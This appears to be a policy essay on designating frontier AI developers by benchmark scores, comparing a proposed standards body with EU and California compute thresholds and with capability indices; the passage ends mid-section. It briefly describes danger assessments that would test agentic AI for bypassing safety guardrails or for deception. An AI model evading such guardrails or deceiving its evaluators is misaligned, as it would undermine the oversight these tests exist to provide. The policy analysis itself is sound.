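# Designating frontier AI developers by benchmark: criteria, eligibility, prestige and self-certification

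## What frontier lab status would be

"Frontier Lab" is a status that Demis Hassabis proposed in July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, for organisations whose AI models reach set scores on set benchmarks. Nobody awards it yet. In ordinary industry usage, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is an organisation responsible for at least one such model. That usage is loose, so each law or voluntary scheme for frontier models has to specify which models count.

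A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with one point for each right answer. The cut-off, which Hassabis calls a "threshold", is the lowest score at which a model counts as frontier. A designation is a formal decision that a model or developer belongs to a class, and it brings duties or benefits. Self-certification is a developer's declaration that it meets a criterion, which the authority accepts without requiring an independent test first. Hassabis proposes benchmarks, cut-offs and a designation but not self-certification, although the first stage of his plan is hard to run without something close to it.

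### The proposal of 14 July 2026

Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, and was its chief executive when he published the essay. Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* later reported that he was taking on a new role after a leadership shuffle. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reported that he had spent months before publication briefing the Trump administration, rival laboratories and European officials. The month before the essay appeared, a US export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. With no established procedure to follow, the company took two and a half weeks to negotiate their release. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. The plan would therefore also help the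 laboratories, by giving them a known procedure in place of an improvised one.

Hassabis wants the United States to set up a standards body, an organisation that writes test protocols and criteria for an industry. The federal government would oversee it, and industry would provide most of its money. It would need a large budget to attract world-class technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing requires. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that the board would have an independent majority, including Turing Award winners.

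The body would choose a set of benchmarks and thresholds, and revise them regularly as AI improves. A model that meets the thresholds would be "Frontier-class", and an organisation with such a model would be a "Frontier Lab". Hassabis proposes that these labs at first be encouraged, but not required, to publish model cards (documents that give a model's technical details), keep strong internal cybersecurity, vet key personnel and give safety and security research enough resources.

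Frontier Labs would also voluntarily share their models with the body for review up to 30 days before release. "Up to" makes 30 days a maximum, so a lab that handed over a model two days before launch would still comply with the plan as written. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, instead gave the period as at least 30 days. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", a second stage could quickly follow, in which a frontier model would have to pass before its release in the US market. Hassabis sets no date for that stage and does not say who would decide whether the assessment had met that standard. He also allows for a slowdown in development, which the body could coordinate among the Frontier Labs if the situation demanded it.

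None of this is in force. Kahn relates that within days of the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US securities markets. OpenAI has since confirmed, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), that it is working with Anthropic and Google on such an organisation. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. Meanwhile, the US government has signed up six companies, including Google, to an accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives its milestones as an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31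 January 2027, neither of which involves a benchmark score.

### A test of capability and a test of danger

Hassabis uses the word "benchmark" in connection with two different tests. The first measures how capable a model is, and only this test confers frontier lab status. The second comes afterwards and examines dangers and the safeguards against them. It would include scientific evaluations of what a model can do in cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk fields. Hassabis also proposes testing agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for attempts to bypass safety guardrails or signs of deception. The assessors would check for good practice too, such as digital watermarks on AI-generated images and readable output that lets a human follow the model's reasoning.

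A lab earns the title as soon as its model clears the capability test. The proposal does not require it to wait for the danger assessment, so an organisation could become a Frontier Lab with a model that then failed that assessment. In the later, mandatory stage, it could hold the title for a model it could not legally release in the United States. The encouraged practices are not a condition of the title either, so a lab with poor cybersecurity and no model cards would qualify if its model scored high enough. The status is therefore evidence that an organisation can build a highly capable model, but not that the model is safe.

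Some abilities could count in both tests. Skill at finding flaws in software would help a model pass a threshold that included programming tasks, but it is a reason for concern in the danger assessment, where a good result depends on the safeguards around it.

Frontier lab status is easy to mistake for a safety endorsement when a safety-minded institution grants it. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy hope that a well-built body could give American models a badge of quality, reliability, safety and trust. A capability cut-off cannot provide that badge. Only the danger assessment could, and they warn that there is no settled science of such assessment. They recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model on one date becomes outdated when the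 model changes.

### Prestige and the exemption for other models

Hassabis writes that the designation "would carry significant prestige" and that any organisation could earn it by building models that meet the criteria. In an interview with Axios, he called it "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". Axios introduced the remark by saying that being tested means a lab matters. Hassabis gives no evidence in either place that the designation would carry prestige.

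The essay attaches prestige to the designation, which follows from benchmark scores, while the gloss attaches it to being tested. Prestige gives a lab a reason to submit its models only in the gloss's version, because in the essay a developer that clears the thresholds has the title whether or not it shares a model with the body. For prestige to draw labs into the review, the title would have to depend on taking part, and Hassabis does not make that a condition.

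Models below the thresholds are exempt from the whole process. The exemption depends on the model rather than the kind of organisation that made it, so a start-up with a model above the thresholds would be a Frontier Lab, while a small, cheap model from Google would apparently escape review. Hassabis mentions start-ups and academia as likely makers of exempt models, and TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* summarised the exemption as one for start-ups and academic systems. It makes no difference which country a model comes from, or whether it is closed (available only through the developer's service) or open-weight (with trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify).

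### FINRA, the model for the body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, not-for-profit organisation that regulates brokerage firms in the United States under the supervision of the SEC. It writes rules for its member firms, examines the firms and punishes those that break the rules. FINRA (2024) counts more than 3,250 member firms with more than 625,000 registered representatives. Its funding comes from the firms and other sources, not from taxpayers. Members of the public with no material business tie to a broker-dealer hold most of the seats on its board. The SEC reviews and approves its rules, generally after a public comment period.

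Hassabis borrows FINRA's funding model, federal oversight and mixed board, but not its compulsory membership, at least at first. As FINRA explains to investors, every broker-dealer that sells securities to the public must join, and must pass a substantive review of its business and supervisory systems before it can begin. Examiners then return at least every four years, and every year to some of the riskier firms. FINRA can suspend or ban members. A Frontier Lab in the voluntary stage would face no admission review and no examiner with a right of entry, and the body would have no stated power to expel it. A broker-dealer also comes under FINRA because of what it does, which is simple to establish, while a Frontier Lab would come under the new body because of a score that somebody has to measure.

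FINRA's own record with labels is a reason for caution. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities litigation, looked at the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted". By Kahn's account, it found that FINRA had labelled none, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG's clients may gain from that conclusion. The comparison is also imperfect, because firms dread the "restricted" label but might want to be called a "Frontier Lab". But an organisation that depends on its members' fees has a reason both to withhold a label they dread and to be generous with one they want.

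Other lab heads prefer different approaches. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power from the first day to block a release, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. All of them have an interest in the result. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to complete a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

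### What Hassabis leaves open

Hassabis names no benchmark or cut-off. He does not say whether a model must meet every threshold or only some of them, or whether the thresholds are fixed scores or move with the best model's performance. His plan includes regular updates because benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. But an update can also change how hard it is to qualify, and he gives no rule for setting the new thresholds. Australia's government has similarly left its criteria open. It announced in November 2026 that it would legislate safety duties for "frontier AI" companies, but described frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the thresholds for deciding which companies are covered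 do not yet exist.

The proposal also does not specify who would run the qualifying tests. The body would choose the benchmarks and work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on tests that touch national security. Hassabis wants it to eventually build held-out tests, whose questions developers have not seen and cannot train on. However, he says this when discussing the danger assessments, which the body would at first develop in consultation with the Frontier Labs. He does not say whether the capability benchmarks would also be held out.

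A lab could also lose the status, and the more prestige the title carries, the more losing it will look like a public demotion. If the thresholds rise, a model that qualified in January may fall short by December. Hassabis applies the title to organisations "with" frontier models, which suggests that a lab loses it when its best model no longer qualifies, but he mentions no grace period, review or appeal.

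A lab that does not share its model faces no consequences in the voluntary stage. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* observed that the only incentive for foreign companies is the later condition on access to the US market, and TechCentral found no account of how an American body would compel Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the nonprofit LawZero, told Kahn that he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start. He wanted a clear, precise plan for moving to a mandatory stage, and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

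### Why self-certification comes up anyway

A company's first frontier model poses a problem for pre-release review. Hassabis asks Frontier Labs to share their models before release, but a company becomes a Frontier Lab only when one of its own models meets the thresholds. Someone must therefore score the model before the review can begin, and the company may not yet have given anyone else access to it. Either the company runs the benchmarks and reports the result, or it submits the model for a qualifying test that it has no duty to take. The body could instead test the public version after launch, which would settle the company's status but come too late for a pre-release review of that model. Established labs avoid this problem because an earlier model has already qualified them.

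According to Nguyen and colleagues, outside evaluators currently get access to a frontier system at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. Without a right of access, a new body would depend on what developers chose to show it.

Reporting a benchmark score becomes self-certification if the body accepts the developer's number as proof and grants the title without an independent test. The body could instead ask for the records behind the score and rerun part of the benchmark, or send the model for third-party assessment, which means testing by people who neither built the model nor answer to its developer. Hassabis wants third-party auditors to help with the assessments but doesn't say whether they would check the qualifying scores. Axios called outside testing before release a break with the industry's old standard of self-reporting. That would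 be true of the danger assessment, but developers could still report their own scores to qualify as Frontier Labs.

### The order of decisions

Anyone who wanted to turn the proposal into a working scheme would have to fill these gaps, and some of the answers depend on others. A workable order is this:

1. Decide what the designation is for. A line that only selects models for danger testing can afford to catch a few too many; a title of honour loses its value if it does.
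2. Choose the trigger. Hassabis chose test results, but a scheme can also use training compute (the total arithmetic that went into training a model) or the developer's revenue.
3. If test results are the trigger, choose the benchmarks, the cut-off and the timetable for changing them.
4. Work out which organisation a qualifying model belongs to, and how long the status lasts after a better model appears elsewhere.
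5. Settle who runs the tests, and how much of a developer's own word the body will accept. The answer depends on the benchmarks, since a held-out test is of no use once the developer has the questions.
6. Fix what follows from the status and from a refusal to take part, with an eye to how developers will behave once the title is worth having.
7. Decide who writes the criteria, and who may see and contest them. In practice this may have to come first, because whoever holds the pen will make most of the other choices.

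## Choosing the trigger: training compute, revenue or test results

A trigger is the fact that brings a model or a developer under a rule. Hassabis would use test scores. Legislators have mostly preferred facts that a company can find in its own records, such as the computation used in a training run or last year's revenue.

### The European Union: a compute line with exceptions

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its term for the most advanced models. Under *Article 51* (European Commission text, current to 27 July 2026), a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools that include benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point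 operations (FLOP).

The Act's preamble, in a passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 111*, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. Read literally, this standard rises with every better model, while the training-compute threshold for presuming that a model has these capabilities stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. The presumption therefore covers more and more models that no longer meet the definition.

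The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that a model will meet it. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so this duty can arise before training ends. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines require that argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Test results can therefore take a model out of the class as well as put it in. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class.

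The second route covers models that the compute line misses. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, whose 60 independent experts have held their first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It must consider seven criteria, which the Swedish consultancy Springflod reprints as *Annex XIII* (2024):

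- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including autonomy and access to tools;
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes at 10,000 registered business users;
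- the number of registered end-users.

Benchmark results count towards designation in Europe, but the annex doesn't weight its criteria or set a passing score. In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission says a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The provider of a model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

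### California and the states that followed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). Its compute threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. According to Davis Polk's *California governor signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties, including publishing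 a framework for managing risks.

Revenue therefore determines only how heavy a developer's duties are. A start-up with no sales is still a frontier developer if its training run is large enough, and a rich company cannot become one through revenue alone. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a large technology company cannot avoid the upper tier by training its models in a small subsidiary.

Developers work out their own status. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide on a legal publishing site, has companies list every foundation model they have trained or modified, estimate the total compute for each, and then check group revenue. This is effectively self-certification, but a company benefits from finding that it falls below the threshold, whereas with a prestigious title it would benefit from qualifying.

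Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it. According to the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee (APCP, 2025), they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. BCLP's *From veto to victory* explains that the state's Department of Technology must instead review the definitions every year, beginning by January 2027. The department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects the review to "scope creep", the prospect that a fixed threshold will cover more and more developers as computing gets cheaper.

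California had earlier considered using benchmarks. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) compares successive versions of SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 on commonly used benchmarks. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced the benchmark test with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. The benchmark test would have extended the bill to capable models below the compute threshold, but the cost requirement exempted models above it that cost $100 million or less to train.

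According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use both training compute and revenue as triggers. The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act are pending in Congress. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover a developer that has a model at 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The blueprint would limit the law to a handful of companies and have the regulator adopt a capability-based definition "in time".

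### What training compute measures

The great advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it in advance. A common estimate for the main stage of training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just over California's threshold. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Once the developer has chosen the two numbers, it knows whether the law will apply, months before anyone can test the model. Bullock and colleagues add that regulators can verify compute relatively easily, and that it tracks capability more closely than parameter count or dataset size alone.

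Training compute does not track capability closely enough to decide borderline cases. Bullock and colleagues describe compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and they warn that better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. That standard has become harder to meet since developers found a second way to use compute.

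In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its answers improved when it had more time to reason, and other leading developers soon copied the approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took far less than 10^26 operations to train. Training totals leave out the computation a model uses to answer, so two models with the same total can now perform very differently.

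Compute is also open to more dispute than its supporters suggest. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates that post-training, the refinement after the main run, had grown from about 1 per cent of the training budget to between 10 and 20 per cent. Suppose a developer spends 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP on the main run. If post-training makes up 10 per cent of the total, the total is 9.4 × 10^25, below California's line. At 20 per cent it is 1.06 × 10^26, above the line. SB 53 settles this case by counting post-training, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder ones:

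- Does the computation count if it went into generating artificial training data?
- If a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, does the lost work count?
- If a model keeps learning after release, when does its training end?

Two states could use different accounting methods, so the same model might be a frontier model in one and not in the other. A developer could also choose the method that keeps its model below the threshold. These problems matter a great deal near the threshold, where developers have the most reason to exploit them, but little for a model ten times over it.

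### How many models a fixed line catches

Another JD Supra note on SB 53 cites a projection that around 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. One company can make many of these models, but a title given to every company that made one would still do little to identify who was at the frontier.

Developments since then are consistent with the projected direction but are a weak test of the projected numbers. ARI, writing after three states had passed their laws, judged that only the largest training runs reached 10^26, so California's threshold still singled out large efforts. Europe's lower threshold was already becoming less selective. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Neither source gives an actual count, but Article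 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models in the European class, which would allow a proper comparison with the forecasts.

The Commission can raise the threshold through a delegated act, which changes details of an EU law without full new legislation. It has explained that it could also add thresholds. France and Germany were already pressing for a higher threshold in July 2025 to ease the burden on their firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. Despite its power to change the threshold quickly, the Commission had still not committed to a revision in April 2026, and the text of 27 July still had the original figure.

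A relative line would need fewer decisions. The rule could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run, so the line would rise automatically as the leading developers used more. But a company could no longer determine its status from its own records alone. It would also need to know how much compute its largest rival had used, which developers often keep secret.

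### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies based on their size. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office. Singer and colleagues list him as now working for OpenAI, which either kind of trigger would cover.

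Part of the case for a company-wide rule is that it can deal with dangers that no threshold for individual models can capture. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run dozens of small models together, each below the compute threshold. Two models could also be more dangerous together than either is alone, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other can explain how to make biological weapons.

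It also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers continually adjust their systems, so a law that requires a report for every new model must specify how large an adjustment counts as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities, and separately on any big decision in between. They compare AI with finance, where a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators, by contrast, can start with the product, because a manufacturer's later actions seldom make a drug more dangerous once it has shipped.

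Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their trigger. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that such a split would be obvious among so few companies. The second is that dangerous abilities could spread to developers who spend far less. They accept that their trigger might then be inadequate, and admit that they have no "very good answer" for risky systems behind the frontier.

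The second objection is more serious than Ball and Ramakrishnan allow, because a developer can be at the frontier without spending much. They argue against a compute threshold because new methods may produce strong models with much less compute. But compute is a large part of the cost of AI research, so such methods would also cut spending, and a spending threshold would miss the same developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan could reply that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. That has mostly been true, but a spending threshold could still miss a newcomer. Their sample definition is also ambiguous. It covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of human-level reasoning across many fields, and a company with a large research budget could dispute which projects have that aim.

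Revenue has the same weakness to a greater degree, because a well-funded laboratory that has released nothing may have no revenue at all. A revenue threshold spares small firms and is easy to audit, so it is a sensible way to decide who should bear the cost of extra duties. But it would make no sense as the condition for a title, because a company could earn the title of Frontier Lab by selling more of an ordinary product.

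What triggers a rule is a separate question from whom it binds. SB 53 uses a model to identify a developer, then places duties on the developer. Hassabis's plan does the same but uses benchmark scores instead of training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the problems of a model-based trigger.

| Rule and status | Unit covered | Trigger | Who measures | When the answer is available | Who can change it |
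|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, compute presumption (in force) | Model | More than 10^25 FLOP | Developer, which notifies the Commission | Often before training ends | Commission, by delegated act |
| EU AI Act, designation (in force) | Model | Commission decision on seven criteria, including benchmarks | Commission, sometimes after an alert from the scientific panel | Once there is evidence of capability or reach | Commission, by delegated act |
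| California SB 53 (in force) | Developer, through its models | More than 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million group revenue | Developer | Compute at the start of training; revenue after the year ends | Legislature, on yearly advice |
| ARI (proposal) | Developer | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million a year on training | Not specified | At the start of training, if spending is high enough | Regulator reviews the compute line on a fixed cycle |
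| Ball and Ramakrishnan (sample text) | Developer | More than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, spent or planned | Not specified | When the company sets its budget | Policymakers |
| Hassabis (proposal) | Developer, through its models | Scores above set thresholds | Not specified | Once a testable version exists | Standards body |

### Test results

Of these triggers, only test scores measure capability, which is what "frontier" means. They reflect a model's ability whether it came from a huge training run, a better method or long reasoning at the time of use. A test-score trigger would have covered o1-mini, and it would exclude a model that was expensive to train but performed poorly. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 also uses capability as its trigger.

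Test results identify a developer later than training compute does. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, but it can test a model only once the model exists, and scores from the middle of training may be a poor guide to the finished product. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that capabilities are hardest to establish during training, when some of the dangers first appear. According to the preamble to the EU Act, even a finished model's full range of abilities may be better understood once it is on the market. A rule that must apply during training, such as a duty to protect an unreleased model from theft, therefore has to take effect before reliable scores are available.

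Scores also depend on how the test is run. Allowing a model more reasoning time raises its score, so a rule that sets a cut-off must also set the time allowed. Benchmarks' answer keys contain errors too. Developers can also influence their own results, and their incentives depend on what a high score brings. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law attached burdens to dangerous abilities, companies would have a reason not to look for them. A title awarded for high scores would instead tempt companies to inflate their results.

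### Compute to screen, tests to decide

Training compute and test results have weaknesses at different times, so a rule can use each when it works. Compute would determine only which models need a test, and the test result would determine whether the developer is designated.

1. A developer that plans a training run above a low compute line notifies the standards body before the run starts.
2. The body schedules a test and fixes its conditions, including the reasoning time and tools that the model may use.
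3. The developer submits the version it intends to release.
4. If the score reaches the cut-off, the developer becomes a Frontier Lab and the model goes on to the danger assessment. If it does not, the developer gets no title.
5. A developer below the compute line can ask for a test. The body can also call in a model below the line when it has good evidence of high capability, much as the European Commission can designate one.

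Suppose the screening threshold is 10^25 FLOP of training compute and the cut-off score is 70 out of 100. Four hypothetical models show how the results would differ from using a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute | Score if tested | Compute line at 10^26 alone | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 | 81 | Frontier | Frontier |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | 58 | Frontier | Not frontier |
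| C | 2 × 10^25 | 74 | Missed | Frontier |
| D | 6 × 10^24 | 72 | Missed | Missed, unless step 5 brings it in |

Model B is the expensive failure, and model C is the efficient one that California's compute threshold would miss. Model D shows why the fifth step is necessary. Without it, a model would have to pass both the compute threshold and the test, and a similar requirement to meet two criteria narrowed SB 1047. The fifth step lets some models qualify by meeting only one.

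The screening line should be low because testing an ordinary model wastes only some money and a few days, whereas failing to test a frontier model leaves a gap in the scheme. But the line cannot be very low, since Bertuzzi's report implies that even 10^25 would bring in tens of models. One workable formula would set it at a third of the smallest training compute of any model that had reached the cut-off in the past year. If that model were C, the line would fall to about 7 × 10^24, and model D would still be just below it. If D's developer then asked for a test and passed, the line would drop to 2 × 10^24 for the following year. The body would adjust the line to evidence instead of waiting for a political decision, though it would have to watch the number of tests.

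Designation by benchmark leaves out a model that nobody has tested, whereas the EU's AI Act puts a high-compute model in the class until its provider proves otherwise. The Act's default is prudent for safety duties, because a developer cannot escape them by withholding the model from testing, but it is wrong for a title, because it would reward an expensive training run with prestige. A scheme can use both defaults, so that a developer that passes the compute line and refuses the test takes on the duties without getting the title. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) makes the broader point that different AI policies merit different criteria for inclusion.

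The combined rule would also cover a company's first frontier model, which Hassabis's plan covers only after someone has scored it. The company would have to notify the body in time for the model to be tested before release. But this works only if notification is compulsory, and Hassabis's first stage is voluntary. The body would also need a way to check the compute figures it received. The European Commission gained one on 2 August 2026. From that date, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains, it can demand information and access to models, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their global turnover.

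## Choosing the benchmarks and setting the cut-off

### General ability or dangerous ability

The designers of a scheme that designates developers by test results must decide what the tests measure before they set a passing score. The tests could measure general capability, in areas such as mathematics, programming and unfamiliar puzzles, or specific dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems.

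Hassabis would base the title on general capability, whereas Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, based its criteria on danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order covered broadly applicable models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, even if they had safeguards. The order's interim compute thresholds also reflected danger, with 10^26 operations for a general model but only 10^23 for one trained mainly on biological sequences.

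The two kinds of test can rank the same models differently. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model since September 2026, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that, in the same launch tables, the model came fourth on a general index from the analytics firm Artificial Analysis and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. A cut-off that covered only the top three models on the Artificial Analysis index would have exempted GPT-6 Astra despite its perfect ExploitBench score.

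Tests of a single danger can also give different results. Astra scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, another security benchmark, according to the programmer Simon Willison, and noze reports 39 per cent on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Even with these lower scores the model is not harmless, because an attacker who succeeds four times in ten is a serious threat. Whoever sets the passing mark on a danger test has to base it on a judgement about what success at the tasks would let someone do.

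General capability is the better basis for the title of frontier developer, because that is what "frontier" describes. But if it were the only criterion, a small model built to find software flaws would be exempt from the danger assessment. The standards body could prevent this by requiring the assessment for any model that scores high on a danger test, without giving its developer the title.

### One benchmark, several benchmarks or an index

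A single benchmark is easy to explain, but it rewards developers who are good at one thing. With a set of benchmarks, the body must decide how many a model has to pass.

Suppose a model's true ability lies exactly at the cut-off on each of three benchmarks, so that it has an even chance of passing each one. If the results are independent, the model passes at least one 87.5 per cent of the time and all three only 12.5 per cent of the time. An "any" rule is therefore lenient and an "all" rule is strict, even when the cut-offs are identical. One bad benchmark can also decide the outcome under either rule, because a test that has become too easy admits everyone under "any" and a test with faulty questions can exclude everyone under "all". A two-out-of-three rule gives the borderline model an even chance, and one bad test can't admit or exclude everyone by itself.

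An index combines the results into one number instead. The best-documented example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks and comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A plain average of scores would be unfair, because models take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. The index therefore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes the aim as placing model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on a single numerical scale.

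Epoch AI uses this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50 per cent. A more capable model should score higher.

Nobody knows any of the three quantities beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them all together:

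1. It collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent after adjustment to a common range.
2. It searches for the values of C, D and α that make the formula's expected scores fit the real ones, allowing some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Models that took several tests provide the links between those tests.
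3. This produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI reports the mean, with an interval that has a 90 per cent probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.
4. It stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other models' intervals therefore describe their position relative to these two.

Epoch AI's example compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model at 150 should score 59 per cent on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A standards body that set its cut-off at 150 could therefore keep it at the same level when changing tests by requiring 59 per cent on WeirdML or 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

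An index has drawbacks as a legal trigger. Epoch AI periodically refits all the values with new data, so a model's number can change even if nobody has retested it. A developer just above the line could therefore lose its title because of other companies' results. A single scale also hides differences between models, since one that is excellent at programming but weak at mathematics may get the same number as one with the reverse strengths. The entry rule fails at the extremes, because a model that scored above 90 per cent on nearly every available benchmark might not have four usable results. The index can remain useful after models saturate a single test, but it needs a supply of harder tests.

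The body must also set the cut-off, which should depend on the best model's score because the frontier moves. On each revision date, the body could set the cut-off a fixed distance below the top score and keep it there until the next revision. If the top score were 160 and the distance ten points, the cut-off would stay at 150, so no developer would lose its designation between revisions because a rival's model scored higher. The distance should be larger than the uncertainty in the models' scores, or the cut-off would separate models that the tests cannot distinguish.

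### Sampling error

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its makers could have asked, so a model that would answer half of all such questions correctly will score above 50 per cent on some samples and below it on others. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a share p of right answers on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or √(0.25/n) at a score of 50 per cent. About 95 per cent of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

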